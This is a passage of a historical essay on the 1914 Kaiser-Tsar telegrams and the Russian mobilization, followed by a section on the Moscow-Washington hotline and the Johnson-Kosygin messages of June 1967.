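Russian partial mobilization, aimed only at Austria-Hungary, would involve the military districts of Kiev, Odessa, Moscow and Kazan. General mobilization would add the districts facing Germany. On the morning of 29 July the Tsar signed one decree for partial mobilization and another for general mobilization, so that Sazonov could use either if Austria-Hungary did not stop, according to Mental Floss' *The Opening Shots of The Great War*.

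At three that afternoon the chief of the Russian general staff, General Nikolai Yanushkevich, gave the German military attaché his word of honour that nobody had called up a single man or horse, and offered to put this in writing. The attaché already had reports of reservists joining their units in Warsaw and Vilna, and he told Berlin he thought the general was trying to mislead him. Yanushkevich had the signed decree for general mobilization in his pocket. He later defended his statement by saying he had not yet issued the decree.

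Early that evening the German ambassador, Count Friedrich Pourtalès, gave Sazonov a warning from Bethmann that further Russian mobilization would force Germany to mobilize too. The warning led Sazonov and the generals to conclude that war with Germany was probably coming and that a partial mobilization would leave them badly prepared for it. The Tsar agreed by telephone to general mobilization, and an officer took the order to the central telegraph office in St Petersburg.

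The Kaiser's telegram of 6.30 p.m. reached the Tsar between nine and ten, just before the order for general mobilization was due to go out. The Tsar telephoned his war minister and Yanushkevich and told them to cancel it and order only partial mobilization. Yanushkevich objected, but the Tsar replied that he would not be responsible for a "monstrous slaughter" (Daily Kos, *WWI The Death of Peace XVI Emperors Talk Men March*). Some officials did not hear of the change for a while, and at eleven o'clock one was still telling the French ambassador that Russia would secretly begin general mobilization.

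Žukas, citing Clark, notes that the Tsar changed his mind within twenty minutes of receiving the telegram, and calls this one of the most striking moments of the correspondence. But he gets some of the timing wrong. He places the Tsar's proposal about The Hague after the cancellation, although the Tsar sent it at 8.20 p.m., before the Kaiser's telegram arrived. He also dates the start of secret partial mobilization to 24 July, when ministers only agreed to it in principle. They began preparatory measures on 26 July and ordered partial mobilization on 29 July.

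The order of the telegrams matters because it may have misled the Tsar. At 8.20 p.m. he had asked the Kaiser to explain Pourtalès's harsh language. About an hour later a friendly telegram arrived, and in his next message he thanked the Kaiser for his "quick answer". Daily Kos' *Countdown to World War I July 30 1914* (2014) points out that the Kaiser had written it before he saw the question, in reply to the Tsar's first appeal. The Tsar probably thought his cousin had responded at once and was disowning the ambassador's threat.

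The Kaiser had conceded nothing. He defended Austria-Hungary, called Serbia's written promises worthless, and suggested that Russia remain a spectator. But he also said that he had agreed to mediate because the Tsar had asked him to, and that Russian military measures would jeopardize his mediation. This gave the Tsar a practical reason to wait. If anyone could restrain Austria-Hungary, it was the Kaiser, and general mobilization would apparently end his efforts.

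The cancellation lasted about twenty hours. On the afternoon of 30 July Sazonov spent about an hour persuading the Tsar to order general mobilization again. (Žukas says this was settled by midday, but the Tsar recorded in his diary that he received Sazonov after lunch.) Sazonov then telephoned Yanushkevich with the order and told him he could now smash his telephone, so that the Tsar could not cancel it a second time. The mobilization telegrams went out at about six.

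The hours gained were useful because Bethmann was really trying to restrain Austria-Hungary for most of 30 July. If its leaders had agreed to stop, Sazonov would have found it much harder to persuade the Tsar, but they chose to continue the war.

The Kaiser never learned during the crisis that he had stopped the Russian general mobilization. The Tsar did not tell him, perhaps because he would have had to admit ordering it. The facts came out in 1917, when a Russian court tried the former war minister. Chelius gave the Kaiser the opposite impression. He reported on 30 July that Prince Trubetzkoi, a member of the Tsar's entourage, had thanked God for the Kaiser's telegram. Trubetzkoi said that it had deeply impressed the Tsar, but that mobilization against Austria-Hungary had already begun and Sazonov had convinced the Tsar that he could not turn back.

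### The Hague proposal

In his telegram of 8.20 p.m. on 29 July, the Tsar wrote that it "would be right" to hand the Austro-Serbian problem to "the Hague conference". He meant the international court of arbitration at The Hague, set up in 1899 by a peace conference he had initiated. In its reply to the ultimatum, Serbia had already offered to submit the dispute to that court or to the great powers.

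We know how the Kaiser reacted because he wrote comments on the telegrams and reports he received. Kautsky, a German socialist who had gone through the Foreign Office's files after the revolution of 1918, printed many of them in *The Guilt of William Hohenzollern* (1920). The Kaiser wrote "Now then!!" beside the request to explain the ambassador's tone and put an exclamation mark beside the mention of The Hague. He added "Thanks likewise" where the Tsar had written that he relied on his cousin's wisdom and friendship.

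Bethmann telegraphed Pourtalès at once to clear up the supposed difference between the ambassador's language and the Kaiser's. He added that a Hague conference was "of course" out of the question. The Kaiser's next telegram dealt with the complaint about the ambassador at some length and did not mention The Hague.

Kautsky calls arbitration the "direct way to peace" and blames the German government for rejecting it. The proposal deserved an answer, but he probably makes too much of it. The court could hear a dispute only if both sides agreed, and Austria-Hungary had already refused to negotiate over the Serbian reply and had begun shelling Belgrade that day. The Tsar did not seem to have much faith in the idea. He gave it one sentence, set out no procedure or timetable, and did not repeat it in any of his three remaining telegrams. The German government could have tested his sincerity by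 asking him to stop his preparations while a court considered the case, but nobody in Berlin tried.

### "Decided five days ago"

At 1.20 a.m. on 30 July, a few hours after cancelling general mobilization, the Tsar wrote that the military measures now in force had been "decided five days ago for reasons of defence on account of Austria's preparations". He hoped they would not interfere with the Kaiser's mediation. He seems to have thought the date would reassure the Kaiser, since measures decided on 25 July could not be a response to anything Germany had done since.

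The Kaiser took it as a confession. He wrote in his comments that Russia was almost a week ahead, and that the Tsar had been mobilizing "behind my back" while asking him for help, as Daily Kos recounts. He concluded that the request for mediation had been a trick to hold Germany back, and added, "My work is at an end!"

The Kaiser had misread the sentence. The Tsar wrote that the measures had been *decided* five days before and had *now* come into force. Ministers had agreed on 24 July that Russia would mobilize four districts if events required it, and the Tsar had confirmed this on 25 July. The order to mobilize them was only hours old. But the Kaiser was not entirely wrong, because Russia had been making other preparations since 26 July, including some near the German frontier.

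His own government already knew most of this. According to documents the German Foreign Office later printed, Chelius reported on 25 July that regiments had broken off their manoeuvres and that Russia seemed to be preparing fully for mobilization against Austria-Hungary. On 27 July the Russian war minister told the German attaché which four districts would mobilize if Austro-Hungarian troops crossed the Serbian frontier. On 29 July the Russian government officially informed Berlin that those districts were mobilizing.

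What the Tsar wrote was true and revealed little that German officials did not know. It did so much damage because Russian generals had spent three days denying it on their word of honour, so the Kaiser treated an honest remark as an accidental admission. It also made the Kaiser look foolish, since he had just told the Tsar that his own mediation depended on Russian restraint.

Later that day he wrote a much longer comment on a report from Pourtalès, which Kautsky prints in full. Sazonov had told the ambassador that Russia could no longer cancel its mobilization. The Kaiser asked why, in that case, the Tsar had appealed to him three days later without mentioning the order. He decided the Tsar had appealed "pro forma to calm his awakened conscience". He then accused Britain, France and Russia of a plot to destroy Germany, which he thought his uncle Edward VII had begun and George V had completed.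 German agents, he wrote, must stir up the Muslim world so that Britain would "at least lose India". By then he had also read Grey's warning of 29 July, which accounts for much of his anger at Britain.

The telegram the Kaiser sent at 3.30 that afternoon was far calmer. He warned that Russian mobilization would leave his mediation "endangered if not ruined" and that the whole weight of the decision now lay on the Tsar's shoulders. Bethmann had drafted the telegram and told the Kaiser it would be an especially important document for history. He had also advised him not to declare his mediation over before Vienna answered.

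Tatishchev might have explained the remark about the five days if he had gone to Berlin. The Tsar had announced that Tatishchev would leave with instructions on the evening of 30 July. That afternoon, Tatishchev sat in on Sazonov's audience with the Tsar. Once the Tsar agreed to general mobilization, the journey had little purpose, and Tatishchev never went.

### The Tsar's solemn word

The two telegrams of 31 July also crossed. The Kaiser reminded the Tsar of their friendship, which he said his grandfather had bequeathed to him on his deathbed, and of the support he had given Russia in its last war. He asked the Tsar to stop the military measures that threatened Germany and Austria-Hungary. The Tsar wrote that stopping them was technically impossible, but he gave his "solemn word" that his troops would take no provocative action while negotiations with Austria-Hungary continued.

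Helfferich, in *The genesis of the great war in the light of official documents*, a German wartime pamphlet, accused the Tsar of not mentioning Russia's general mobilization. The accusation is fair, because the Tsar referred only to "our military preparations", which he said Austria-Hungary's mobilization had made necessary, although he had extended them to the German frontier the evening before. Austria-Hungary had mobilized mainly against Serbia until it ordered its own general mobilization on 31 July.

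Yet the promise may well have been sincere, and some German officials had reason to think so. On 30 July the Kaiser's military representative in St Petersburg telegraphed that the Russians had mobilized out of anxiety and "without aggressive intentions". Kautsky quotes this report, which the German Foreign Office left out of its published selection. On 31 July Bethmann wrote to London that Russia might have acted on a false rumour that Germany had mobilized, which had circulated in Berlin the day before.

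The German generals objected to Russian troops being ready to fight, even if they accepted that the troops would not move for the moment. Pourtalès made this point to Sazonov at about midnight on 31 July, when he delivered the demand that Russia stop its military measures within twelve hours. Sazonov said that the Tsar's word of honour ought to satisfy Berlin, but that it applied only while there was still hope of a settlement. Pourtalès asked whether Russia would keep the peace even if it could not reach agreement with Austria-Hungary, and Sazonov could not promise that it would. Pourtalès replied that nobody could then blame Germany for refusing to let Russia get further ahead.

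### The last two telegrams

At 2 p.m. on 1 August, two hours after the German deadline, the Tsar wrote that he understood why Germany had to mobilize. He asked for the same guarantee he had given, that mobilization did not mean war and that they would go on negotiating.

German diplomats could have made the danger of mobilizing clearer to the Tsar. On 26 July Bethmann had instructed Pourtalès to warn the Russian government that mobilization meant war. On 31 July he sent similar notes to St Petersburg and Paris, but only the one for Paris contained the sentence "Mobilization inevitably means war". Kautsky suggests it may have been left out of the Russian note because the generals wanted to avoid hurrying the Russians, or because Bethmann wanted to keep a way open for talks. The Russians did not recognize their note as an ultimatum. Pourtalès does not seem to have known what the German war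 plan required. He met the Tsar on 31 July, and according to Mental Floss' *France Mobilizes, Germany Declares War on Russia*, both men assumed that Germany could mobilize without going to war at once.

By the time the Tsar sent his request, the German declaration of war was on its way. Bethmann's office had telegraphed it to Pourtalès at 12.52 p.m., with instructions to deliver it at five, Berlin time, if the Russian reply was unsatisfactory. Pourtalès asked Sazonov three times whether Russia would stop its measures. Sazonov said no each time, and Pourtalès handed him the declaration at about six, Berlin time. In his haste, Pourtalès left in both versions of one sentence, one for a Russian refusal and one for a failure to reply.

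Germany may not have needed to declare war on Russia on 1 August. Grand Admiral Tirpitz thought the declaration was a mistake, and he recalled that Moltke saw no value in it. Germany planned to attack in the west first and could have left Russia without a formal answer for a few more days. Even so, Germany would have found it very awkward to give the kind of guarantee the Tsar wanted, because it was about to invade France, Russia's ally.

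The Kaiser's last telegram definitely came after the declaration of war. Bethmann submitted it to him at 9.45 p.m., and the Berlin telegraph office received it at 10.30. The Kaiser wrote that he had not yet received an answer to his demand and so had been obliged to mobilize. He said that only an "immediate affirmative clear and unmistakable answer" could avoid endless misery, and that meanwhile the Tsar must order his troops not to cross the frontier.

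Baffled, Sazonov telephoned Pourtalès, who was about to leave for Stockholm, to ask how the Kaiser could make such a request after declaring war. Pourtalès could only suggest that the telegram was a day old. Kautsky's explanation is that the Kaiser and his advisers had all stopped thinking clearly.

A less dramatic possibility is that Bethmann still saw a small chance of a Russian concession. Pourtalès had telegraphed Berlin that he had delivered the declaration, but the message never arrived, so at 9.45 p.m. Bethmann did not know what Sazonov had answered or whether the two countries were at war. Even if there was no chance of a concession, the request about the frontier would have been useful, since Germany was leaving few troops in the east and wanted Russia to appear the aggressor.

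### What the German government published

Within days of the outbreak of war, the German Foreign Office published nine of the ten telegrams. The subtitle of its English edition was "How Russia and her Ruler betrayed Germany's confidence". The missing telegram contained the Tsar's proposal about The Hague. Several others had the wrong time or no time.

| Telegram | In the German selection | Actually sent |
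|---|---|---|
| Kaiser's first telegram | 28 July, 10.45 p.m. | 29 July, 1.45 a.m. |
| Tsar's first appeal | 29 July, 1 p.m. | 29 July, 1 a.m. |
| Tsar's proposal about The Hague | missing | 29 July, 8.20 p.m. |
| Kaiser's warning that the Tsar must decide | 30 July, 1 a.m. | 30 July, 3.30 p.m. |
| Tsar's remark about the five days | 30 July, 1.20 p.m. | 30 July, 1.20 a.m. |
| Kaiser's last telegram | 1 August, no time | 1 August, 10.30 p.m. |

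Some of these may have been honest mistakes, but all of them helped Germany's case. They made it seem that the Kaiser wrote first and the Tsar took until the next afternoon to respond. They also made it seem that on 30 July the Kaiser warned the Tsar in the middle of the night, and that the Tsar admitted twelve hours later that he had been preparing all along. In fact the Kaiser's warning was a response to the Tsar's remark. The wording confirms this, because the Kaiser referred to what the Tsar had told him about mobilizing against Austria-Hungary. The time of 3.30 p.m. for the Kaiser's warning comes from Žukas, who takes it from Mombauer's edition of the documents. *The Willy-Nicky Telegrams* gives 1.20 a.m., which would have been too early for the Kaiser to answer that remark.

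The German narrative placed the last telegram before the paragraph about mobilization at 5 p.m., so a reader would have assumed that the Kaiser had answered the Tsar straight away and made one more effort before calling up his army. Kautsky prints this order of events next to the real one.

The omission of the Hague proposal was probably deliberate. The Kaiser began his telegram of 30 July by thanking the Tsar for his message and denying that Pourtalès had contradicted him. The German selection leaves out those sentences and starts the telegram with Pourtalès's instructions. Anyone who read the original opening would have wondered which message the Kaiser was answering. The editors also numbered the first five telegrams they printed consecutively.

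The Russian government published the missing telegram on 31 January 1915. The German Foreign Office replied that it had considered the telegram unimportant. This was not absurd, given how little the Tsar himself did with the idea, but it does not explain why someone cut the opening of the Kaiser's answer.

Most of the 1914 telegrams had been in print for three years by September 1917. Žukas writes that the journalist Herman Bernstein first released them that month, but Bernstein's discovery was an earlier series, from 1904 to 1907. The Kaiser's handwritten comments became public after the war and badly damaged his reputation. In a review of Kautsky's book, The Spectator (1920) said they removed "all doubt as to his guilt".

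### Were the emperors sincere?

Between the wars, many historians thought the telegrams were sincere. The American historian Sidney Fay believed that the Kaiser was honestly mediating and that the Tsar, though conciliatory, could not resist his generals. Fay's *The Origins of the World War* argues more broadly that none of the powers wanted a European war, and critics have accused him of favouring Germany. The Italian historian Luigi Albertini also took the telegrams seriously, as part of how the two governments made decisions. He thought the Tsar looked for a way to avoid war until the last days but was too weak to stick to one.

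Fritz Fischer rejected this interpretation in the 1960s. He argued that Germany had deliberately sought war and that Bethmann used the telegrams to put the blame on Russia. He called the Kaiser's efforts "a theatrical performance" and pointed to Bethmann's remark about an important document for history. John Röhl, the Kaiser's biographer, developed the argument. Gordon Martel, who holds a milder version, thinks Bethmann encouraged the appeal to the Tsar mainly so that Russia would look like the aggressor if war came, but accepts that it was also a diplomatic signal. These summaries, and those that follow, come from Žukas.

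Bethmann was clearly thinking about blame, but that does not mean he wanted the telegrams to fail. An appeal for peace could help him whether or not the Tsar agreed to it. His advice of 30 July shows that he wanted the Kaiser both to leave a good record and to keep the offer of mediation open. The misleading selection of telegrams published in August is weaker evidence for Fischer than it looks, because it shows much more about how officials used the telegrams once the war had started than about why they had sent them.

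The Kaiser was vain and quick to believe in plots, but his private comments also suggest that he really thought he was mediating. He was furious when the Tsar wrote that Russia's military measures had been decided five days earlier, and he felt that his cousin had deceived him. If he had only wanted proof of Russian guilt, the telegram should have pleased him.

The German government briefly considered moderating its support for Austria-Hungary, but probably a day later than Gerd Krumeich, a pupil of Fischer's, suggests. Krumeich sees the Kaiser's first telegram as the turning point. On the evening of 28 July, as officials were preparing that telegram, Bethmann was still avoiding any pressure on Vienna. He changed course only after Grey's warning reached him the next night.

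Clark and T. G. Otte argue that the governments were signalling to each other in the language of family letters, and that the monarchs mostly passed on official policy. They are less interested in whether the two men meant what they wrote. Clark thinks the telegrams could delay decisions but not change either power's basic position. McMeekin goes further and blames the Tsar's advisers, who he says were preparing for war while the emperors exchanged assurances of peace. William Mulligan, in his history of the war's origins, gives the telegrams little or no attention.

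Clark's view fits the German telegrams well, since Bethmann largely wrote the texts that the Kaiser signed. It fits the Tsar less well, because a telegram from the Kaiser led him to overrule his foreign minister, war minister and chief of staff on the night of 29 July. Žukas gives this episode appropriate weight and concludes that the telegrams were neither private diplomacy nor mere stagecraft. He adds that most recent historians consider them important only in connection with Russian mobilization. That connection is narrow, but general mobilization set the German war plan in motion, and the Tsar delayed it for most of a day.

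## The Moscow–Washington hotline from its design to 7 June 1967

In 1958 Thomas Schelling, an economist who worked on nuclear strategy, and Jess Gorkin, the editor of the American magazine *Parade*, suggested to officials in Washington that the American president and the Soviet premier should have a direct line. In 1960 Gorkin published an open letter about the idea and raised it with the Soviet premier, Nikita Khrushchev, and John F. Kennedy, who was running for president. Both men were interested, but the two governments moved slowly (Simon and Simon). Kennedy's secretary of state, Dean Rusk, advised him to propose a telephone line at the Vienna summit of June 1961, but nobody brought it up there. The American government made a formal proposal in April 1962, the Soviet government submitted a draft treaty in June, and then the talks stalled.

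The Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 revived proposals for a direct line. Kennedy and Khrushchev had to negotiate the removal of Soviet nuclear missiles from Cuba through embassies and telegraph offices, much as governments had in 1914. *In Case of Emergency* (Maranzani, 2013) reports that the Americans took more than twelve hours to receive and translate one of Khrushchev's messages. The slowest telegram from Vienna to London at the end of July 1914 had taken about as long. The Soviet ambassador in Washington, Anatoly Dobrynin, recalled in his memoirs that a Western Union messenger came by bicycle to collect his enciphered telegrams. On 28 October Khrushchev had his agreement to withdraw the missiles read out on Moscow radio so that Kennedy would hear it sooner.

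After that, Moscow and Washington agreed within months on an idea that had made no progress since 1958. Nautilus Institute's *Nuclear Hotlines* points out that this was an exception, because they still disagreed about most other ways of reducing nuclear danger.

### How the line worked

American and Soviet representatives signed a memorandum in Geneva on 20 June 1963. According to Atomic Archive's *Hot Line Agreement (1963)*, it required each government to keep its own end of the line working continuously and to deliver messages promptly to its leader. The White House (1963) announced that the line would help reduce the risk of war "by accident or miscalculation", which was its main purpose. According to the Stanley Center (2020), American officials thought neither side was likely to start a nuclear war on purpose, because the results would be so terrible, and they worried more about a war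 that began by mistake.

The hotline used teletype machines, which print at one end of a wire what an operator types at the other. Each leader wrote in his own language, and the receiving government translated the messages. The Americans therefore supplied Moscow with Latin-alphabet machines, and the Soviets supplied Washington with Cyrillic ones. The main cable ran through London, Copenhagen, Stockholm and Helsinki. A radio circuit through Tangier carried technical messages between the operators and served as a backup, according to an extract from David Kahn's *The Codebreakers* reprinted by Det danske Fredsakademi.

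Because the cable crossed four other countries, the two governments encrypted everything they sent over it. They used one-time tapes, long strips of random characters that the machines combined with the text. A message encrypted this way is unbreakable if nobody else has a copy of the tape and the operators never reuse it. Each government made the tapes for its own messages and delivered them through its embassy in the other's capital. Using one-time tapes also meant that neither government had to show the other the cipher machines it used for its secrets.

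Operators tested the line every hour by sending passages from literature and other texts with no political meaning. The Americans sent theirs on even hours and the Soviets on odd ones, so they would have noticed a fault within an hour or so.

The planners first considered a telephone but chose text because they feared that leaders speaking in a crisis might lose their tempers, phrase something badly or decide too quickly, and that interpreters might make mistakes. With a written message, a leader could consult his advisers before answering. The memorandum did not require either government to tell its ambassadors quickly what its leader had written, and this omission caused trouble for the Soviet side on 6 June 1967.

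### The first use

Accounts differ on when the two governments first used the line. Some say the Americans used it on 22 November 1963 to tell Moscow of Kennedy's death. *Hot Line*, a page on a website about Israel's attack on the American ship Liberty on 8 June 1967, mentions annual New Year's greetings. Simon and Simon call the war of June 1967 the first of eleven known episodes in which either side used the hotline during the Cold War.

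These claims can all be true. The US State Department describes the message of 5 June 1967 as the first "substantive" one since the line opened on 30 August 1963. Operators had been typing to each other every hour for almost four years, and they could easily have also sent greetings or news of a death, but neither leader had used the line to deal with a crisis.

### Three weeks of silence

Neither Johnson nor Kosygin used the hotline between 12 May 1967, when the Soviet leadership gave Egypt its false report about Israeli troops, and 4 June. They and their officials communicated by other means. On 24 May Boris Sedov, a KGB officer at the Soviet embassy in Washington, told an American official that the Soviet Union would enter the fighting if the United States did. On 27 May Kosygin wrote to Johnson, blaming Israel and warning that Soviet restraint would end if the Arab states suffered. The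 next day Johnson asked Kosygin to act in parallel with him to prevent war, and Rusk wrote to the Soviet foreign minister, Andrei Gromyko, but neither got an answer.

Simon and Simon think this silence fits the view that the Soviet leaders were not really trying to prevent a war. They point out that Soviet diplomats also turned down chances to negotiate and delayed action at the United Nations. But there is some evidence against this view. On 26 May Kosygin sent the Israeli prime minister, Levi Eshkol, a letter through his ambassador, warning that it was easy to start a fire and much harder to put one out. Kosygin and Eshkol's *The Six-Day War* prints the letter and the reply. JTA's *Soviet Premier Sends Messages to Israel and Egypt on Middle East Crisis* reported at the time that Kosygin had sent a similar message to Nasser.

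The silence on the hotline is weak evidence of Soviet intentions, because Johnson did not use it either. He sent his appeal of 28 May by the ordinary route, and there is no reason to think Kosygin would have answered it if it had arrived in minutes. Johnson also thought he had more time. Egypt's vice-president was due in Washington on 7 June, Israel had promised not to attack while diplomacy continued, and on 5 June Johnson told the British prime minister that he had expected "at least a clean week for diplomacy". The planners had designed the hotline for sudden accidents and misunderstandings, but until 5 June the crisis was a dispute over a closed strait that both governments expected to last.

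### The messages of 5 to 7 June

Jewish Virtual Library's *Lyndon Johnson Administration* reproduces the State Department's edition of the messages, with notes on when operators sent and received them. The table gives Washington time, which was seven hours behind Moscow.

| Sent | From | What he wrote | Minutes to arrive |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 June, 7.47 a.m. | Kosygin | The great powers must stop the fighting. Please use your influence on Israel. | 12 |
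| 5 June, 8.15 a.m. | White House | Here is the message Rusk sent to Gromyko earlier. | 18 |
| 5 June, 8.57 a.m. | Johnson | I agree, and we are supporting action in the Security Council. | 2 |
| 6 June, 5.34 a.m. | Kosygin | We want an immediate ceasefire and withdrawal behind the armistice line. | 9 |
| 6 June, 10.21 a.m. | Johnson | Please support our draft resolution. Our aircraft have not attacked Egypt. | 22 |
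| 6 June, 6.07 p.m. | Kosygin | We have considered your proposals and instructed our representative. | 3 |
| 6 June, 8.23 p.m. | Johnson | Our ambassadors agreed on a simple ceasefire, and the Council has adopted it. | 5 |
| 7 June, 8.18 a.m. | Kosygin | Israel is ignoring the resolution. The Council should meet again. | 5 |
| 7 June, 11.18 a.m. | Johnson | We agree to a meeting. Please counsel moderation. | 7 |

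Each of these messages arrived within twenty-two minutes. Most of the delay now came from people deciding what to say. Johnson took about an hour to answer Kosygin's first message and more than four and a half hours to answer his second. Kosygin took almost seven and a half hours to answer Johnson on 6 June.

Simon and Simon count nineteen messages between the two leaders, including the exchanges of 8 and 10 June. The twentieth message was the repeat of Rusk's message to Gromyko. Kosygin's messages averaged 99 words in Russian and Johnson's 167 in English. Russian has no articles, which explains part of the difference, but Kosygin's messages were also blunter. He probably did not write them alone. The Politburo, the committee that ran the Soviet Union, was in session throughout the war and likely discussed most or all of them. Rusk did much of the American drafting, especially early on, and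 Johnson watched the texts closely. McGeorge Bundy, whom Johnson brought back to the White House to manage the crisis, remembered the meetings as "pretty frenetic".

### Kosygin's first message

Israel attacked Egypt at about 2 a.m. Washington time on 5 June. Walt Rostow, the national security adviser, woke Johnson with the news at about 4.30. At 5.25 Rusk sent a message to Gromyko through the American embassy in Moscow. He wrote that the Americans were "astonished and dismayed" and wanted the Security Council to end the fighting as quickly as possible.

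Just before eight o'clock the secretary of defence, Robert McNamara, telephoned Johnson to say that the hotline was operating and that Kosygin wanted to know whether Johnson was in the room with the machine. Johnson said he could be there in ten minutes. He asked what the Soviets would want to do next, and McNamara said he did not know.

The American terminal was in the Pentagon, not the White House. The Liberty Incident reports that McNamara had the line extended to the White House when he learned this. But during the recorded call he told Johnson there was already "a hook-up" in the White House Situation Room, so any extension must have come earlier.

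Llewellyn Thompson, the American ambassador in Moscow, was in Washington during the war and helped to interpret the messages. In an interview the following year, which Davis wrote up in *Memorandum of Conversation*, he recalled that the Soviet operators had asked more than once when Johnson would arrive. He also remembered an embarrassment over how to address Kosygin. The American operators had asked their Soviet counterparts, who suggested "Comrade Kosygin". Dobrynin, in Moscow at the time, was startled to see an American president use the phrase. Some of the Russians wondered whether Johnson was making fun of them, but Dobrynin guessed what had happened.

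Kosygin wrote that all the great powers had a duty to stop the fighting at once, and that the Soviet government "has acted and will act in this direction". He hoped Johnson would put pressure on Israel, since Johnson had every opportunity to do so. Johnson had a quick translation at 8.15 and a better one at 8.30. He replied at 8.57 that he would use all his influence to end the hostilities and was pleased to learn Kosygin was doing the same. The official translation was not ready until 10.08. Nothing went wrong as a result, but his quick reply shows that a written channel did not stop a leader from answering in a hurry.

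The two leaders had told each other almost nothing new, but American officials found the exchange encouraging. Later that morning Eugene Rostow, the under secretary of state and Walt Rostow's brother, told the Israeli chargé d'affaires that the contacts with Moscow had been "quite constructive" and that the Soviets had not blamed Israel. He asked for a rapid ceasefire. The good impression faded that evening, when the Soviet government publicly demanded that the United Nations condemn Israel and hinted that it might act on its own.

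### Did Moscow write it in advance?

Simon and Simon argue that the Politburo had Kosygin's message ready before the war started. Kosygin had inspected the hotline machine beforehand and remarked that he might soon need it. Soviet intelligence had detailed reports of when Israel was likely to attack. Soviet officials often drafted statements days ahead, and on 5 June Soviet media broadcast reports written before the fighting began. In the message, Kosygin mentioned only Israel and Egypt, although Jordan and Syria had also been fighting for hours, and an embassy could have delivered the whole message later that day.

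They also argue that Kosygin was not replying to Rusk. They calculate that Rusk's message reached the American embassy in Moscow at 1.25 p.m., and that Kosygin left the Politburo meeting for the hotline room at 2 p.m. They seem to have added eight hours to Washington time, but Moscow was only seven hours ahead in June, so the message could have arrived by about 12.25 p.m., leaving more time for a reply than they allow. They are probably still right, because Kosygin ignored Rusk's one practical proposal, to work through the Security Council.

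Simon and Simon see the message as a diversion. In their account, the Politburo thought the Arab states could win if the war went on long enough, so Kosygin called for peace in general terms while his government stalled. The Soviet ambassador at the United Nations, Nikolai Fedorenko, at first received no new instructions, and overnight he was told more or less to wait and see. The historians Isabella Ginor and Gideon Remez, whose work Simon and Simon draw on, go further and claim that the Soviet leaders had set out to create a war in which they could intervene.

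Other historians think Moscow wanted peace. Roland Popp and Boris Morozov hold that it did throughout, while Fred Wehling attributes its inconsistent behaviour to miscalculation. On this reading, the Soviet leaders had helped start a crisis they could not control, and Kosygin's message was vague because he and his colleagues did not know what was happening or what to do. Simon and Simon admit that the Politburo might not have heard about the fighting in Jordan and Syria when Kosygin sent the message.

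There is fairly good evidence for an early draft but not for a trick, since a government that expects a war may well prepare an appeal to stop it. It is also doubtful that Moscow was playing for time. The Soviet embassy in Cairo knew within hours of the attack that Israel had destroyed the Egyptian air force. If this news had reached the Politburo, its members had little reason to want the war to continue. If it had not, they may not have known about Jordan and Syria either, which could explain why Kosygin left them out even if there was no early draft.

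The text of Kosygin's message does not show whether he wanted the fighting to stop, because he could have sent it just as easily if he did not. He promised no specific action and revealed nothing that the Americans could check. His behaviour the next day is better evidence that he wanted the fighting to stop, at least by then. On 8 June Walt Rostow sent Johnson an intelligence report, also in the Jewish Virtual Library collection. Rostow commented that Kosygin might have considered sending more aircraft to Egypt on 6 June but was "obviously reluctant" and was trying to use a ceasefire to avoid it.

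### The ceasefire terms of 6 June

In New York on the evening of 5 June, the American ambassador to the United Nations, Arthur Goldberg, offered Fedorenko a draft resolution. It called for an immediate ceasefire and a "prompt withdrawal" of troops behind the armistice lines that had separated Israel from its neighbours since 1949. Goldberg had added that this would not affect anyone's rights or claims, and that all sides should refrain from acts of force "regardless of their nature". Fedorenko wanted a ceasefire and withdrawal without these additions, because Soviet diplomats saw them as a way to undo Egypt's closure of the Straits of Tiran. He asked for a break to consult his government.

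By then it was early morning in Moscow, and the Politburo had gone home. Its members had apparently decided on Kosygin's next message before their meeting ended at 3 a.m., so they could not have taken account of the latest talks in New York. Kosygin sent it more than nine hours later. The deputy foreign minister, Vasili Kuznetsov, seemed unaware of the delay. He met the American chargé d'affaires in Moscow at noon, about half an hour before the message went out, and spoke as if Kosygin had sent it the night before. Simon and Simon suggest that the Soviet leaders may have held the message back to avoid giving the Americans a negotiating advantage overnight, but accept that this is speculation.

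Kosygin asked for an immediate ceasefire and withdrawal. Johnson answered that Goldberg's draft already provided for both, and quoted its main paragraph. He also explained why he could not ignore the Straits. To persuade Israel to leave the Sinai, President Eisenhower had promised in 1957 that the United States would support free passage through them. From this explanation, Kosygin could learn which part of the draft Johnson would find hardest to give up.

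The message came too late to help Fedorenko, who was already meeting Goldberg again and still had his old instructions. Nathaniel Davis, a member of the White House staff, reported at 1.15 p.m. that Fedorenko had asked Moscow for new ones. Davis thought the Soviets had "a genuine disadvantage" because their communications were slower. He noted that every hour of delay helped Israel, whose army was still advancing.

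To save time, another Soviet deputy foreign minister, Vladimir Semyonov, then risked being overheard by telephoning the mission in New York on an open line. He told it to arrange a meeting with Goldberg as soon as its new instructions arrived. Gromyko had signed instructions for Fedorenko to accept a ceasefire with withdrawal if he could get it, and otherwise a simple ceasefire, even if the Arab governments objected.

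When the two ambassadors met that afternoon, Goldberg wanted it understood that the American draft would open the Straits, but Fedorenko would not agree. They settled on a resolution calling for a ceasefire "as a first step", with no mention of withdrawal. Both had their governments' approval by about 5.15 p.m.

At 6.07 p.m. Kosygin told Johnson over the hotline that he had considered Johnson's proposals and issued the necessary instructions. He hoped that the Council would vote that day for an end to the fighting "with the withdrawal of troops behind the armistice line". Kosygin was asking for a withdrawal that Fedorenko had just given up. Simon and Simon say the message told Johnson only what he already knew, but Thompson understood it better when he said that Fedorenko had agreed "to a resolution Kosygin now wanted to get away from".

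Johnson's advisers were surprised and delighted that Fedorenko had accepted a simple ceasefire. They discussed whether to honour the offer Johnson had made that morning or hold the Soviets to the simple ceasefire, and they all wanted to take advantage of Fedorenko's acceptance. Johnson waited until the Security Council had unanimously adopted the resolution, then told Kosygin that their ambassadors had agreed on it. Thompson thought the Americans would probably still have accepted a resolution that included withdrawal.

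The hotline carried Kosygin's message in three minutes, but his ambassador had made it pointless about an hour earlier. Slow communications were only part of the reason, since Gromyko's instructions allowed Fedorenko to accept a simple ceasefire and Goldberg had tied withdrawal to the Straits. But if Fedorenko had received his instructions in the morning, he could have tested Johnson's offer while it was still open. By four in the afternoon Walt Rostow was telling Johnson that a simple ceasefire might be the best result, because the United States could then use Israel's gains to negotiate a lasting peace.

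A better resolution might not have changed the war. Israel's representative had told the Americans that his government would take a "frigid attitude" to any call for withdrawal, and Israel was slow to obey even the simple ceasefire.

### "You know where our carriers are"

In the same message of 6 June, Johnson complained about a rumour that American aircraft were protecting Israel and attacking Arab forces, which Cairo radio had begun reporting early that morning. Crowds attacked American embassies and consulates, and Egypt broke off relations with the United States later that day.

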